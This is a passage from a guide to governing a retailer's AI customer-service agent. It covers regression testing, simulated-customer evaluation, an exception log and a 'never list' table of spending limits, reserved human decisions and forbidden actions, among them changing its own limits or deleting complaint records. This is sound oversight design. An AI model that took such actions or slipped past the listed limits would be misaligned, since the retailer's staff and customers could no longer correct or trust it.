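A new model can behave differently even if its supplier describes it as an improvement, so the retailer should rerun every test that involves a conversation. It should also ask the supplier for a fixed version of the model, because otherwise the agent could change without anyone at the retailer changing it. Mishra and colleagues suggest turning the failures that testers find into regression tests, which a team repeats after each change to check that old faults haven't come back.

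When the retailer compares two versions of its agent, it has to keep the simulated customers the same. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. If the retailer updated the agent and the customer model at the same time, the success rate could rise because the customers had become easier to serve, even if the agent had not improved.

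The entries need a review when there are new products or laws, because rerunning old tests can't reveal a missing rule. If the retailer starts selling built-in ovens, the 30 days will run from installation for more customers, and customers may make a new kind of claim, for damaged kitchens. When the ICO publishes its final guidance on automated decisions, the compliance officer should reread the credit entries. A small change, such as a new tool or a new field in the order records, needs at least the boundary tests and a few dozen replays.

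### A log of exceptions

People will sometimes have good reason to make an exception to the list. The log should record what each exception allows, who approved it, why, and when it ends. Without an end date, a temporary limit soon becomes a permanent one that nobody approved. After a fire at a courier's depot, for example, an entry might read: "14 May, 10.20 a.m. Finance director raised the cap on missing parcels from £200 to £700 an hour, because of the depot fire. Ends 15 May, 6 p.m." The gateway should restore the old cap automatically at that time.

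Someone outside the refunds team should read the log each month. If the same exception appears three times in a quarter, the list entry is probably wrong and its owner should propose a permanent change. Many different exceptions from one manager may mean she finds the list easier to bypass than to use.

### The finished list

Version 1 of the retailer's never list takes effect on 1 March 2027. "Person decides" marks a reserved decision, and "Never" marks a prohibited action. A person also decides anything above a stated limit.

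| Entry | Limit for the agent | Reason | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | £133 per customer in 90 days; £1,600 an hour in total; £200 an hour for missing parcels | Above £133, a review costs less than the errors it prevents | Refunds manager | 1 June 2027 |
| Refuse a refund or close a disputed claim | Person decides | The customer bears the cost of a mistake | Refunds manager | 1 September 2027 |
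| Make a goodwill payment | £10 if the driver is over three hours late | Any amount can set a precedent | Refunds manager | 1 September 2027 |
| Give a discount | One single-use code per customer a year, never below the price floor | Customers share discounts | Sales manager | 1 September 2027 |
| Hold an order for suspected fraud | 24 hours | The customer may be honest | Finance director | 1 June 2027 |
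| Approve credit | The sum requested, if £100 a month is left; £20,000 a day in total | A loan can harm the borrower | Credit officer | 1 June 2027 |
| Decline credit, offer less or cut a credit limit | Person decides | Wrong refusals rarely come to light | Credit officer | 1 June 2027 |
| Let a borrower pay later | One short pause | A refusal can push her into default | Collections manager | 1 June 2027 |
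| Start debt collection | Person decides, after trying to reach the customer | She may be ill or bereaved | Collections manager | 1 June 2027 |
| State or agree to a contract term | Approved paragraphs only | One sentence can bind the retailer for years | Sales manager | 1 September 2027 |
| Reject a complaint or approve a final response | Person decides | The agent may repeat its own mistake | Compliance officer | 1 September 2027 |
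| Take any decision not in the register | Person decides | Nobody has assessed it | Managing director | 1 September 2027 |
| Send a refund to a different account | Never | An obvious target for fraud | Finance director | 1 March 2028 |
| Delete or alter complaint records or claim photos | Never | The customer may need the evidence | Compliance officer | 1 March 2028 |
| Set a price or interest rate for one person | Never | The customer can't see or contest it | Sales manager | 1 March 2028 |
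| Admit or deny fault for injury, damage or a breach of contract | Never | It can affect insurance and mislead the customer | Compliance officer | 1 March 2028 |
| Refuse or delay a request to speak to a person | Never | Customers need a way past the agent's mistakes | Refunds manager | 1 March 2028 |
| Change its own limits or permissions | Never | Every other entry depends on this one | Finance director | 1 March 2028 |

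The entries on paying refunds, holding orders, credit and debt come up for review first, because three months of live use will show whether the retailer's estimates for them were right. If an owner misses a review date, the agent's limit for that entry should expire two weeks later, and a person should then handle those cases. The owner's team will have to do the extra work, which should be enough to get the review done.
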